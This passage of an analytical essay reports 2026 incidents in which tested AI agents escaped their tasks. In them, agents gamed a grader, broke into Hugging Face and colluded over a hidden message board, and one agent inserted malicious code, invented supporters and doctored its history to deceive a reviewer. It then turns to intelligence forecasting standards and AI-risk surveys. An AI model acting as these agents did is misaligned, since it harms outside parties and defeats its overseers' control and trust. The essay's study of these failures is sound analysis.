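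He also worries that AGI could help small groups produce propaganda more effectively. He expects this propaganda to leave people more divided and less willing to trust anyone, rather than unite them behind the message of the AGI's owner. That would make it harder for a country to respond to an epidemic or to AGI itself.

Fearon writes that he has no considered view on another danger in Mitre and Predd's list, that of AI systems acting on their own. His case against a decisive advantage assumes that governments control AGI and want to avoid losing their cities, which is why the threat of nuclear retaliation deters them. An AI system outside anyone's control might depend on power stations and data centers, but it would have no population to lose, and a country under attack might not know where to aim.

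## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

Fearon had no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. Several did so in the summer of 2026, when AI agents being tested for hacking skills broke into or attacked computers that had nothing to do with the tests. People who fear AGI see these incidents as early evidence that developers are losing control of their systems, while many security engineers see badly run tests and familiar kinds of break-in.

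### The main cases

Over a weekend in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, the break-in looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, intending to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. On July 8 one agent found a way to leave messages for the others, and over the next five days roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than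 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11 and ended on July 13, when the company locked them out. Around 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model.

The damage was small. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking exercises, according to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI did not notice the attack until after the FBI had heard about it, according to Reuters sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

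At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Anadolu Agency reports that this happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Interruptrr's *When AI Escapes* lists a similar case at Meta.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents had to find hidden data in a simulated network. Between July 25 and 28, agents in ten runs took 19 unapproved actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI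 found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models never did in 44 runs. These rates are rough, partly because the runs were not independent. Some agents used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left.

### What the agents were after

The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face because they were trying to cheat on a test. Each exercise in the test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a program through one particular weakness, but in an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the exercises that weakness cannot be used. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the grading software. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the grader to check how they had found those answers, so they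 searched for information about the grader. About 60 percent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues classified were mainly trying to understand or reach the grader, while roughly 30 percent were looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

They were wrong about the grader. OpenAI had not set it up to check their methods, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

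Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access. These objections rarely changed what the agents did. A search of the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

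These findings about motives are less certain than the numbers of agents and messages. OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential information from the published report. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyze them. The investigators warn that the model may have described the agents too charitably or exaggerated their coordination, and they could not rule out that it lied.

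### The case for ordinary security failure

A commentator in The Dossier argues that every publicly examined "rogue" incident came from an improperly secured test. The commentator writes that "software does not have an independent desire for freedom," so the useful question is what the system had access to.

OpenAI's record supports much of this criticism. On June 26 an agent gained administrator access to the shared system that agents later used for their messages. On July 4 heavy agent activity caused an outage on that system. OpenAI investigated, replaced the system and allowed the tests to restart on July 7, and the agents were exchanging messages again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warnings. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded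 Future, finds that the agents mostly used methods familiar from human attacks.

Security practitioners made the same point in September, after Amodei warned that AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months. Derek Banks of Black Hills Information Security told SC Media that agents had made known attacks faster and larger but had not invented new kinds, and that the defenses were the basic measures companies had neglected for years. Diana Kelley of Noma Security called a takeover of the internet "a huge leap". She thought poorly controlled agents could credibly run large networks of hijacked computers, and recommended giving agents as little access as possible and dividing networks into separate parts. Dave Gerry of Bugcrowd worried more about a system with too much access doing exactly what it was told than about machines deciding to end humanity.

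Practitioners disagreed about how serious the incidents were. Dana Simberkoff of AvePoint told SC Media it was "hard to overstate how serious this is", because developers do not fully understand why their systems behave as they do. Banks also dismissed stories of agents setting up their own message boards, saying his teams did not see this in practice. But his teams see attackers using AI, while the message board involved an unreleased model inside OpenAI. Investigators there recovered the board's contents.

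The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) relates the attack to the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 argument that very complex systems will have accidents even when people manage them well, and to the Morris worm of 1988. A graduate student released the worm to measure the early internet, and it disabled about 10 percent of the connected machines. The accident led to the first computer emergency response team, and the commentary recommends building a similar capacity to respond to AI agents rather than banning whole categories of experiments. The comparison is limited because the student wrote the worm to copy itself, though it did so faster than he expected, while nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

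### What a bad setup leaves unexplained

A misconfiguration can explain how an agent reached the internet, but not why it attacked somebody once there. The AISI case isolates the second question because no agent escaped. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 112 of the 122 runs, the agents did not misuse their internet access.

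The task partly explains the agents' behavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it appear that the agent could not succeed without going beyond the task's limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but says this does not fully explain the behavior, since some agents acted the same way with the correct instructions.

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) blames the wording of the rules. He concludes from AISI's prompt that the models broke no rules but found loopholes in them, like a genie that grants a wish in an unwelcome way. AISI acknowledges that it had not told the agents to avoid social engineering. But this explanation fits the OpenAI case less well. ExploitGym's instructions clearly limited agents to the specified weakness. One agent recognized the limit, writing,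 "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," but others went on to ignore it.

Nobody had set the agents' intermediate aims, such as deceiving the grader and breaking into another company, which partly supports the concerned reading that they pursued ends of their own. But their final aim, a passing score, came from OpenAI. Their cooperation is harder to explain by that aim, because some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks so that others could learn about the grader. Many of these agents thought they had already disqualified themselves and had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher also noted that the company had trained agents to work together in certain cases. The cooperation may therefore be a trained habit that carried over to the wrong situation, which would still be a failure of control.

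A system that keeps working toward a goal by forbidden means can do the same damage whether or not it feels anything. People can therefore fear AI without believing in "SI sentience" ("SI" for "Super Intelligence"), as the Dossier's commentator accuses them of doing.

OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, and that the behavior had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. It admitted to both problems, although a company might prefer to blame a surprising model rather than its own negligence. The plan in the technical report by OpenAI (2026) includes stronger network protections and changes to how the company trains and audits its models. OpenAI also claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack, but Wijk and colleagues did not check that claim. If it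 is true, the public products are safer than the attack suggests, but it gives little reassurance about unreleased models that run without those safeguards.

The incidents also happened at organizations that should have been among the best prepared. OpenAI and Anthropic have more money and expertise than almost any other AI developer, and AISI's purpose is to find dangerous behavior. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Skeptics can argue that these organizations neglected well-known precautions, so the incidents do not show that those precautions are ineffective. People concerned about AGI find the neglect itself alarming, because the same organizations will work with stronger models.

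### How national-security analysts responded

Several analysts who had already worried about control of AI took the incidents as confirmation. In February, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, had published a study of warning signs, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk, because models had crossed their intended boundaries and acted against real systems without authorization. Helen Toner, who directs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, argues in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the attack exposed a major gap in AI policy.

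CNAS (2026), which had published several skeptical commentaries on AGI, pointed out that the impact on Hugging Face was limited. But it warned that AI's capabilities were growing faster than people's ability to control it reliably, and that the next incident might end differently. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, also called for stronger federal oversight. It carries The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), which complains that almost nobody treated the attack as a scandal. A hawk can want such oversight without wanting to slow the race, since an AI company that cannot contain its own agents may also struggle to keep out Chinese spies.

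Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, called the attack the most consequential hack since the Morris worm, according to a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation. The same commentary quotes Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, who was more worried about malicious actors deliberately deploying swarms of agents. His concern fits the usual outlook of security analysts, who see an opponent with a weapon as the main danger.

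AISI changed its practice most clearly. It used to think models with alignment training might not need explicit instructions to leave outsiders alone. It now assumes a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and wants evaluators to limit the possible damage in advance. Its report says the kind of deception the agent used in pursuit of its task had been "largely theoretical" until recently.

Schneier wrote that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company. Hugging Face did not know at first who had attacked it. Deterrence specialists will recognize the risk that a government in that position blames a rival state for an accident and retaliates before anyone has identified the real cause.

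### What the incidents cannot show about extinction

The RAND researchers who studied extinction listed four things an AI would need to cause it. The agents of 2026 lacked at least three.

| What an AI would need | What the incidents showed |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and AISI's to solve an exercise |
| Control over key physical systems | The agents reached software and data, but no weapons or factories |
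| The ability to persuade or deceive people | An agent tried to deceive a software reviewer and failed |
| The ability to operate without human maintenance | The OpenAI agents depended on the company's computers |

The last of these made the Hugging Face agents much easier to stop. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the attack an early case of AI that had "gone rogue", but notes that the models never copied themselves off OpenAI's computers, so someone could have shut them down. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on July 12 for reasons the investigators could not establish, and the attack faded. After Hugging Face cut off access the next day, some of the remaining agents reported the problem to the others or waited for the connection to return.

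Nobody knows how far the agents would have gone. The agreed scope of the investigation did not include whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behavior. One agent held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen credentials. This evidence is not enough to infer how a more capable agent would act if it controlled a power grid or a laboratory.

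Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she personally saw the attack as a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". There is good evidence that it was a major warning shot, since the agents knowingly ignored limits and hundreds of them worked together. Her suggestion that it might be the last is a forecast about future models. The small amount of damage is not strong evidence against that forecast, because AISI found that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped an agent from succeeding.

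## What standard of evidence should AGI forecasts meet?

Cotra's remark about a last warning shot is a judgment about systems that nobody has built, as is every date for AGI and every estimate of the risk of extinction. American intelligence agencies regularly make uncertain judgments about the future and have written rules for expressing them. AI researchers do not have to follow those rules, but the rules help show how much evidence supports a forecast.

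### What Directive 203 requires

The rules come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. Two opposite failures led to them. The agencies failed to warn of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then exaggerated the danger of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction in a badly flawed October 2002 estimate. The National Intelligence University (NIU) recounts that Congress ordered reviews of analytic quality in 2004, after both failures.

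Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine standards of "tradecraft", or professional method. Analysts must:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources and methods;
2. express and explain their uncertainty;
3. separate information from assumptions and judgments;
4. analyze alternatives;
5. address what the analysis means for the people who will use it;
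6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain any change from earlier judgments;
8. make accurate judgments, including difficult ones;
9. use charts, maps and other visual information where it helps.

Analysts must not avoid a hard judgment just to lower the risk of being wrong, so "nobody can know" is not an acceptable answer by itself. When they state a likelihood, they must use one of two sets of terms.

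| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

This scale works well for questions such as whether a government will fall, but poorly for extinction. It has no term for a chance below 1 percent, where many skeptics put the risk. It also classes a 10 percent chance of human extinction as "very unlikely", and an official who read only those words might miss how alarming the number is.

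Analysts are not allowed to state their level of confidence, meaning how good the evidence is, in the same sentence as a likelihood, because readers confuse the two. If a report said "we have low confidence that an attack is likely", some readers would conclude that an attack was improbable, when the writer only meant that the evidence was weak.

Two coins illustrate the difference between a probability and the confidence behind it. A laboratory has tossed the first 10,000 times and found it fair, while the second comes from a stranger's pocket. A forecaster might put the chance of heads at 50 percent for both, but ten tails in a row should change the estimate much more for the stranger's coin. Low confidence means that new evidence could change the estimate a lot.

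### Kent's reason for fixed words

The idea of tying words of probability to numbers goes back to Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) begins with an officer describing aerial photographs. The officer says that there is a new airfield at a certain place, that it is almost certainly military, and that the country could extend the runways and might well do so. The first statement is a fact, the second a judgment and the third close to a guess, but a listener could easily take all three as equally reliable.

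Kent had learned how much this matters from a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, and was surprised to find that a State Department official had understood something much lower. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

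Kent's proposal to fix the meanings of words like "probable" did not prevail at the time. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, later surveyed how people understood such terms and found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on others. The "could" in "AI could kill everyone" is similarly vague, since the sentence is true whether the chance is one in two or one in a million. People who give a probability and a date for what they fear at least make a definite claim.

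### Testing a date of 2027

Kokotajlo and his co-authors called much of *AI 2027* guesswork, but that caution can disappear when others cite the scenario. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) has a table of AGI predictions in which the entry for the scenario is simply "2027".

A version that followed the directive would restore the uncertainty. The story was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, so his forecast amounted to a roughly even chance of AGI by about the end of 2027. A separate sentence would state low confidence in that estimate, because nobody had yet seen an AI system automate its own development. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes a wider range from Kokotajlo's group, one to ten years for superintelligence. A range also needs a probability, because an 80 percent chance that superintelligence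 arrives within that range is a very different forecast from a 40 percent chance.

Kokotajlo has since moved his date back and then forward again. The directive allows such changes as long as the analyst explains them, and it says that earlier judgments should not unduly constrain new ones. Repeated large changes still suggest that confidence in the forecast should be low.

Intelligence analysts use structured techniques to find the weak points in a judgment. In a key assumptions check, they write down everything that must be true for the judgment to hold. They then ask why they believe each item and what would happen if it were wrong. The 2027 date needs at least three assumptions:

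- AI can learn to choose research questions well, and not only write code and run experiments. If it can't, people remain the bottleneck.
- Companies will have enough chips for the experiments. If they don't, many more artificial researchers will add little.
- Companies will keep going at full speed. The pauses of 2026 made this less certain than it looked when the scenario came out.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed another technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list several explanations or outcomes, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and look for evidence that counts against one and not the others. They provisionally favor the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it. The table applies this technique to findings from 2026.

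| Evidence | AI automates AI research by the end of 2027 | AI speeds up research, but people stay essential into the 2030s | AI progress stalls soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record scores in mathematics and puzzles | Fits | Fits | Counts against |
| METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in pace | Fits | Fits | Counts against |
| OpenAI's finding of only a small speedup | Counts weakly against | Fits | Fits |
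| Human help on over half of the long tasks that OpenAI's "research intern" completed | Counts weakly against | Fits | Fits |

The first two findings get most of the attention, and they weaken the case for a stall. But they can't show which of the first two columns is right, because we would expect rapid progress for now under either. The second column is only slightly better supported, because a system that needs help in late 2026 might not need it a year later.

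### Rewriting Hubinger's 10 percent

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Jacob Coxon's warning in a September 2026 post on X. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but said it would be reckless not to take them seriously, because the people making them see unreleased models.

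The figure is his own, not the company's, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stresses. He gave reasons for it. Gaydio reports that he considered the risk from present models low but worried about AI that builds smarter versions of itself, which he said "is happening faster than we thought". He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. But he did not spell out how people would die, according to MyJoyOnline.

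"More than 10 percent" sets a minimum and no maximum, so it is compatible with 12 percent and with 90 percent. An analyst would ask him which he meant. If he meant a little over 10, a version that followed the directive might read:

> AI is very unlikely (10 to 20 percent) to kill all humans by September 2036. Confidence in this judgment is low. The main source is one researcher, whose view several colleagues share. He has access to unreleased models, but he works for a company with a commercial interest in how people see AI. In laboratory tests, weaker models have deceived people and broken out of simulated environments, but no source describes how an AI would kill everyone. The judgment assumes that AI will soon design far more capable AI, that developers will fail to control the result, that governments will not stop them in time, and that an uncontrolled AI would be willing and able to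 kill everyone. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the probability is much lower. Other possible outcomes are AI that stays under control, a disaster with many survivors, a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive, and progress too slow to create the danger before 2036. The estimate would rise if an AI developed its successor without human help, and fall if there were a reliable way to check a model's goals.

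This version is less striking than the original but more useful to someone who has to act on it, because it shows where people might disagree. For the chance of extinction to be 10 percent, the four assumptions would need an average probability of about 56 percent, each given the ones before it. Someone persuaded by RAND's account of the physical obstacles might accept that figure for the first three assumptions but put the last at 5 percent, which would bring the total below 1 percent. That person and someone who estimates 10 percent could agree completely about how fast AI is improving and still differ more than tenfold on the chance of extinction.

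### Lindsay's near-zero on the same terms

Jon Lindsay's near-zero estimate for AGI is no better supported. It relies mainly on his philosophical account of intelligence, and he gives the same figure for 2027, 2030 and 2041. If he thought AGI was merely difficult, he would give it a higher chance after 14 more years of work, so he evidently regards it as impossible, or nearly so.

Using the directive's lowest term, Lindsay would say that there is almost no chance (1 to 5 percent) of an AI that exceeds people in every area by 2041. In separate sentences, he would have to explain his confidence, state his assumption that general intelligence requires caring, and consider the alternative of a very capable machine that cares about nothing. The outcome Hubinger fears requires only such a machine, so even if Lindsay is right about AGI as he defines it, he has not shown that the risk of extinction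 is near zero.

### What panels and surveys have found

People often call a personal estimate of this kind a "P(doom)", for "probability of doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects some, mostly second-hand. It lists the computer scientist Yann LeCun at less than 0.01 percent, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 percent, and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at above 95 percent. These people are well known partly because of their opinions, so the list is weak evidence of what researchers in general think.

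The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts from June to October 2022 and paid them for persuading one another. Few changed their minds, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organizers' summary. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* gives the estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100 as 3 percent among experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. If the gap had come mainly from facts that one group lacked, months of argument should have narrowed it. It probably came from deeper assumptions, such as how readily to believe in an event without precedent.

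The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024). It questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023 about many aspects of AI, and asked each person one of three questions on extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the tournament, now runs a regular panel of experts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked the panel about a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

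| Group | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 answers) | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | More than 10% of people die because of AI | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
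| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |

"Rapid" here means that by 2030 AI matches or beats the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, the panel's median expert gives a 5 percent chance of the lesser catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity, by 2050. Extinction would also meet that threshold, so the same expert should give it a chance of no more than 5 percent. Hubinger's estimate is therefore at least twice as high, even though it is for a worse event and an earlier date.

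The researchers' answers depended on the wording. Those asked about AI advances causing human extinction or disempowerment gave a median probability of 5 percent. Those asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI gave a median of 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, but random differences between large groups are unlikely to explain a doubling. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

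Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly criticizes how the survey's questions frame the subject. Grace, who leads the survey, defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and says misunderstandings have led people to underrate them. The respondents may also know less about the question than their profession suggests. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

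Another problem is that the estimates depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event on the subject, asked a similar question before it started, gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 25 percent, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

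Low estimates also need careful interpretation. Some of the institute's panelists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. An estimate that is low because the forecaster expects regulation is not an argument against regulation. Policymakers need separate estimates of the risk with and without government action, but most surveys provide only a single figure that mixes the two.

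### What a probability means without a track record

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reject all of these numbers as a basis for policy. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. The first is past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened, and we can't learn from the extinction of animal species whether people could control a superintelligent machine. The second is a reliable theory, such as the physics astronomers use to estimate the risk of an asteroid strike, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is subjective judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a guess that reasonable people can reject.

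They are right that such a number has no authority of its own, because a subjective probability only states a degree of belief. Someone who gives an event a 10 percent chance would consider a bet on it at nine to one fair, and is well calibrated if about one in ten of the events they rate at 10 percent happen. Neither test works for human extinction, because nobody could collect on the bet and there are no past cases on which to score the forecaster.

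But governments can't do without subjective judgment. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* points out that policymakers have to make assumptions about how likely events are, and no table of past cases gives the chance that a particular leader will start a particular war. A government that refuses to estimate the probability of extinction still acts as if it had an estimate, because it either spends money on the danger or doesn't. The demand for justification is most persuasive for measures that are costly and fall heavily on some people, which are the measures that most concern Narayanan and Kapoor.

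Forecasters can at least test themselves on nearer events. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes a project by Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, in which AI systems estimate the chance of losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of humanity. Forecasters can check the estimates for smaller losses within years. The institute's panel also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent, so superforecasters are not complacent about AI in general.

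In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. A single surprise proves little, but it suggests that they underestimated AI progress, and so perhaps its dangers. The 2026 experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe about five times as likely as slow progress would. As a rough illustration, the same adjustment would raise the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38 percent to about 1.9 percent, much closer to the experts' 3 percent.

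### The missile gap, and the missiles in Cuba

In the late 1950s, the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. The figure came from estimates of what Soviet factories could produce, according to a summary of a *Foreign Policy* article by Minval, an Azerbaijani news site. The fear of a "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. After satellites photographed the launch sites, US intelligence agencies estimated in September 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers.

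The forecasters knew little about how many missiles existed, so they assumed the Soviet Union would build as many as it could. Under the directive, analysts must now state such an assumption openly and explain what follows if it is false. Aschenbrenner also reasons from capacity to achievement when he argues from the number of chips in 2027 that somebody will build superintelligence. The Air Force's mistake was corrected using photographs, but nobody can measure progress toward AGI that way.

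Kent's own office made the opposite mistake. On September 19, 1962, it judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because the risk would be far greater than any the Soviet leaders had taken before. An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on October 14. Kent later defended the estimate in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, an essay in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, arguing that the Soviet leaders, rather than his analysts, had misjudged the situation. He had a point, since unlikely events sometimes happen. But the analysts had treated the lack of a precedent as strong evidence, and skeptics who reason that no technology has ever wiped out humanity could make the same mistake.

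John McCone, the CIA's director, had suspected missiles all along because he could see no other good reason for the advanced air defenses that the Soviet Union was installing in Cuba. His reasoning is typical of warning analysis. Instead of estimating what will most likely happen, warning analysts look for the less likely event that would do the most harm, and for the signs that would come before it. Directive 203 allows for this approach by calling the analysis of alternatives especially important when improbable events could have a large impact.

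### When low odds justify action

An estimate can rate a danger improbable while a warning about the same danger calls for action. Whether action makes sense depends on its cost as well as on the odds. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 200, in any unit, and a measure that costs 1 would cut that loss in half. The measure saves 100 if the disaster happens and nothing if it doesn't, so it pays for itself on average when the probability is above 1 percent. In general:

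Probability above which a measure pays = cost / (loss × share of the loss prevented)

The tournament's two estimates fall on opposite sides of this line.

| Probability of the disaster | Average saving | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 0.38 | 1 | −0.62 |
| 3% (experts) | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| 10% (Hubinger's minimum) | 10 | 1 | +9 |

A superforecaster and an expert could both be honest, agree about the cost and the stakes, and still recommend opposite policies. Someone who gave each an even chance of being right would have an average estimate of 1.69 percent and should fund the measure. High estimates strongly affect an average, so critics of P(doom) have good reason to ask where those estimates come from.

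A measure's side effects matter as much as the odds of the disaster it is meant to prevent. If the measure also created a 1 percent chance of another loss of 200, for example by provoking a war or giving a rival a dangerous lead, its average cost would rise from 1 to 3, and it would be worth taking only if the disaster were more than 3 percent likely. The hawks' objection to a slowdown concerns this kind of side effect.

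The calculation fails when the loss has no limit. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he does not know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) argues that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent would be worth doing because it would save more than eight million lives on average. That figure is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points, but if he means a thousandth of a 10 percent risk, it drops to about 820,000. Nobody can measure how much the institute's work would reduce the risk, if at all. If future generations also count, the loss grows so large that almost any proposal seems justified, including contradictory ones.

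The disagreement matters less for low-cost measures. If a measure cost 0.2 instead of 1 and had the same benefit, it would be worth taking at any probability above 0.2 percent, so the superforecaster and the expert would both support it. At a cost of 5, neither would, though Hubinger still should.

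## Which findings would change each side's mind

Superforecasters and AI experts hardly changed one another's minds in the 2022 tournament, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group. It asked people who disagreed about AI risk to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would move one side toward the other (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The forecasts are dated because GPT-4 had just come out, but the method can still help identify what the two sides really disagree about.

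### Eleven skeptics and eleven worriers

The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of its members. The institute did not set out to recruit security analysts, so the results apply to them only by analogy.

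The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. They also estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, fewer than a million people remained or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

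The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, but little of the drop was due to the skeptics' arguments. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were increasingly responding to AI.

### How to score a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants forecast the few dozen most promising. For each event, they estimated how likely it was to happen by 2030 and how high they would put the risk of catastrophe if it did.

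In an example from the report, Alice puts the risk at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she would raise her estimate to 28 percent. If it doesn't, she must lower it to about 15.7 percent, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to her current 20 percent.

The "value of information" is the amount of uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. If *p* is the current estimate, *c* the chance of the event, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ the estimates with and without it, then:

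Value of information = H(*p*) − [*c* × H(*p*₁) + (1 − *c*) × H(*p*₀)]

where H(*x*) = −*x* log *x* − (1 − *x*) log(1 − *x*)

H measures a person's uncertainty and is zero for someone who is certain. Alice's question would remove about 2 percent of her uncertainty, making it as good as some of the concerned group's best questions. Even a dramatic event can score zero if it wouldn't change a forecaster's estimate. In an example from *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's published data and code, a forecaster puts the risk at 3 percent and would keep it there even if a cyberattack killed or injured 100 people.

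A second score, the "value of discrimination", measures how much closer the answer would bring two people on average.

### The best crux closed a twentieth of the gap

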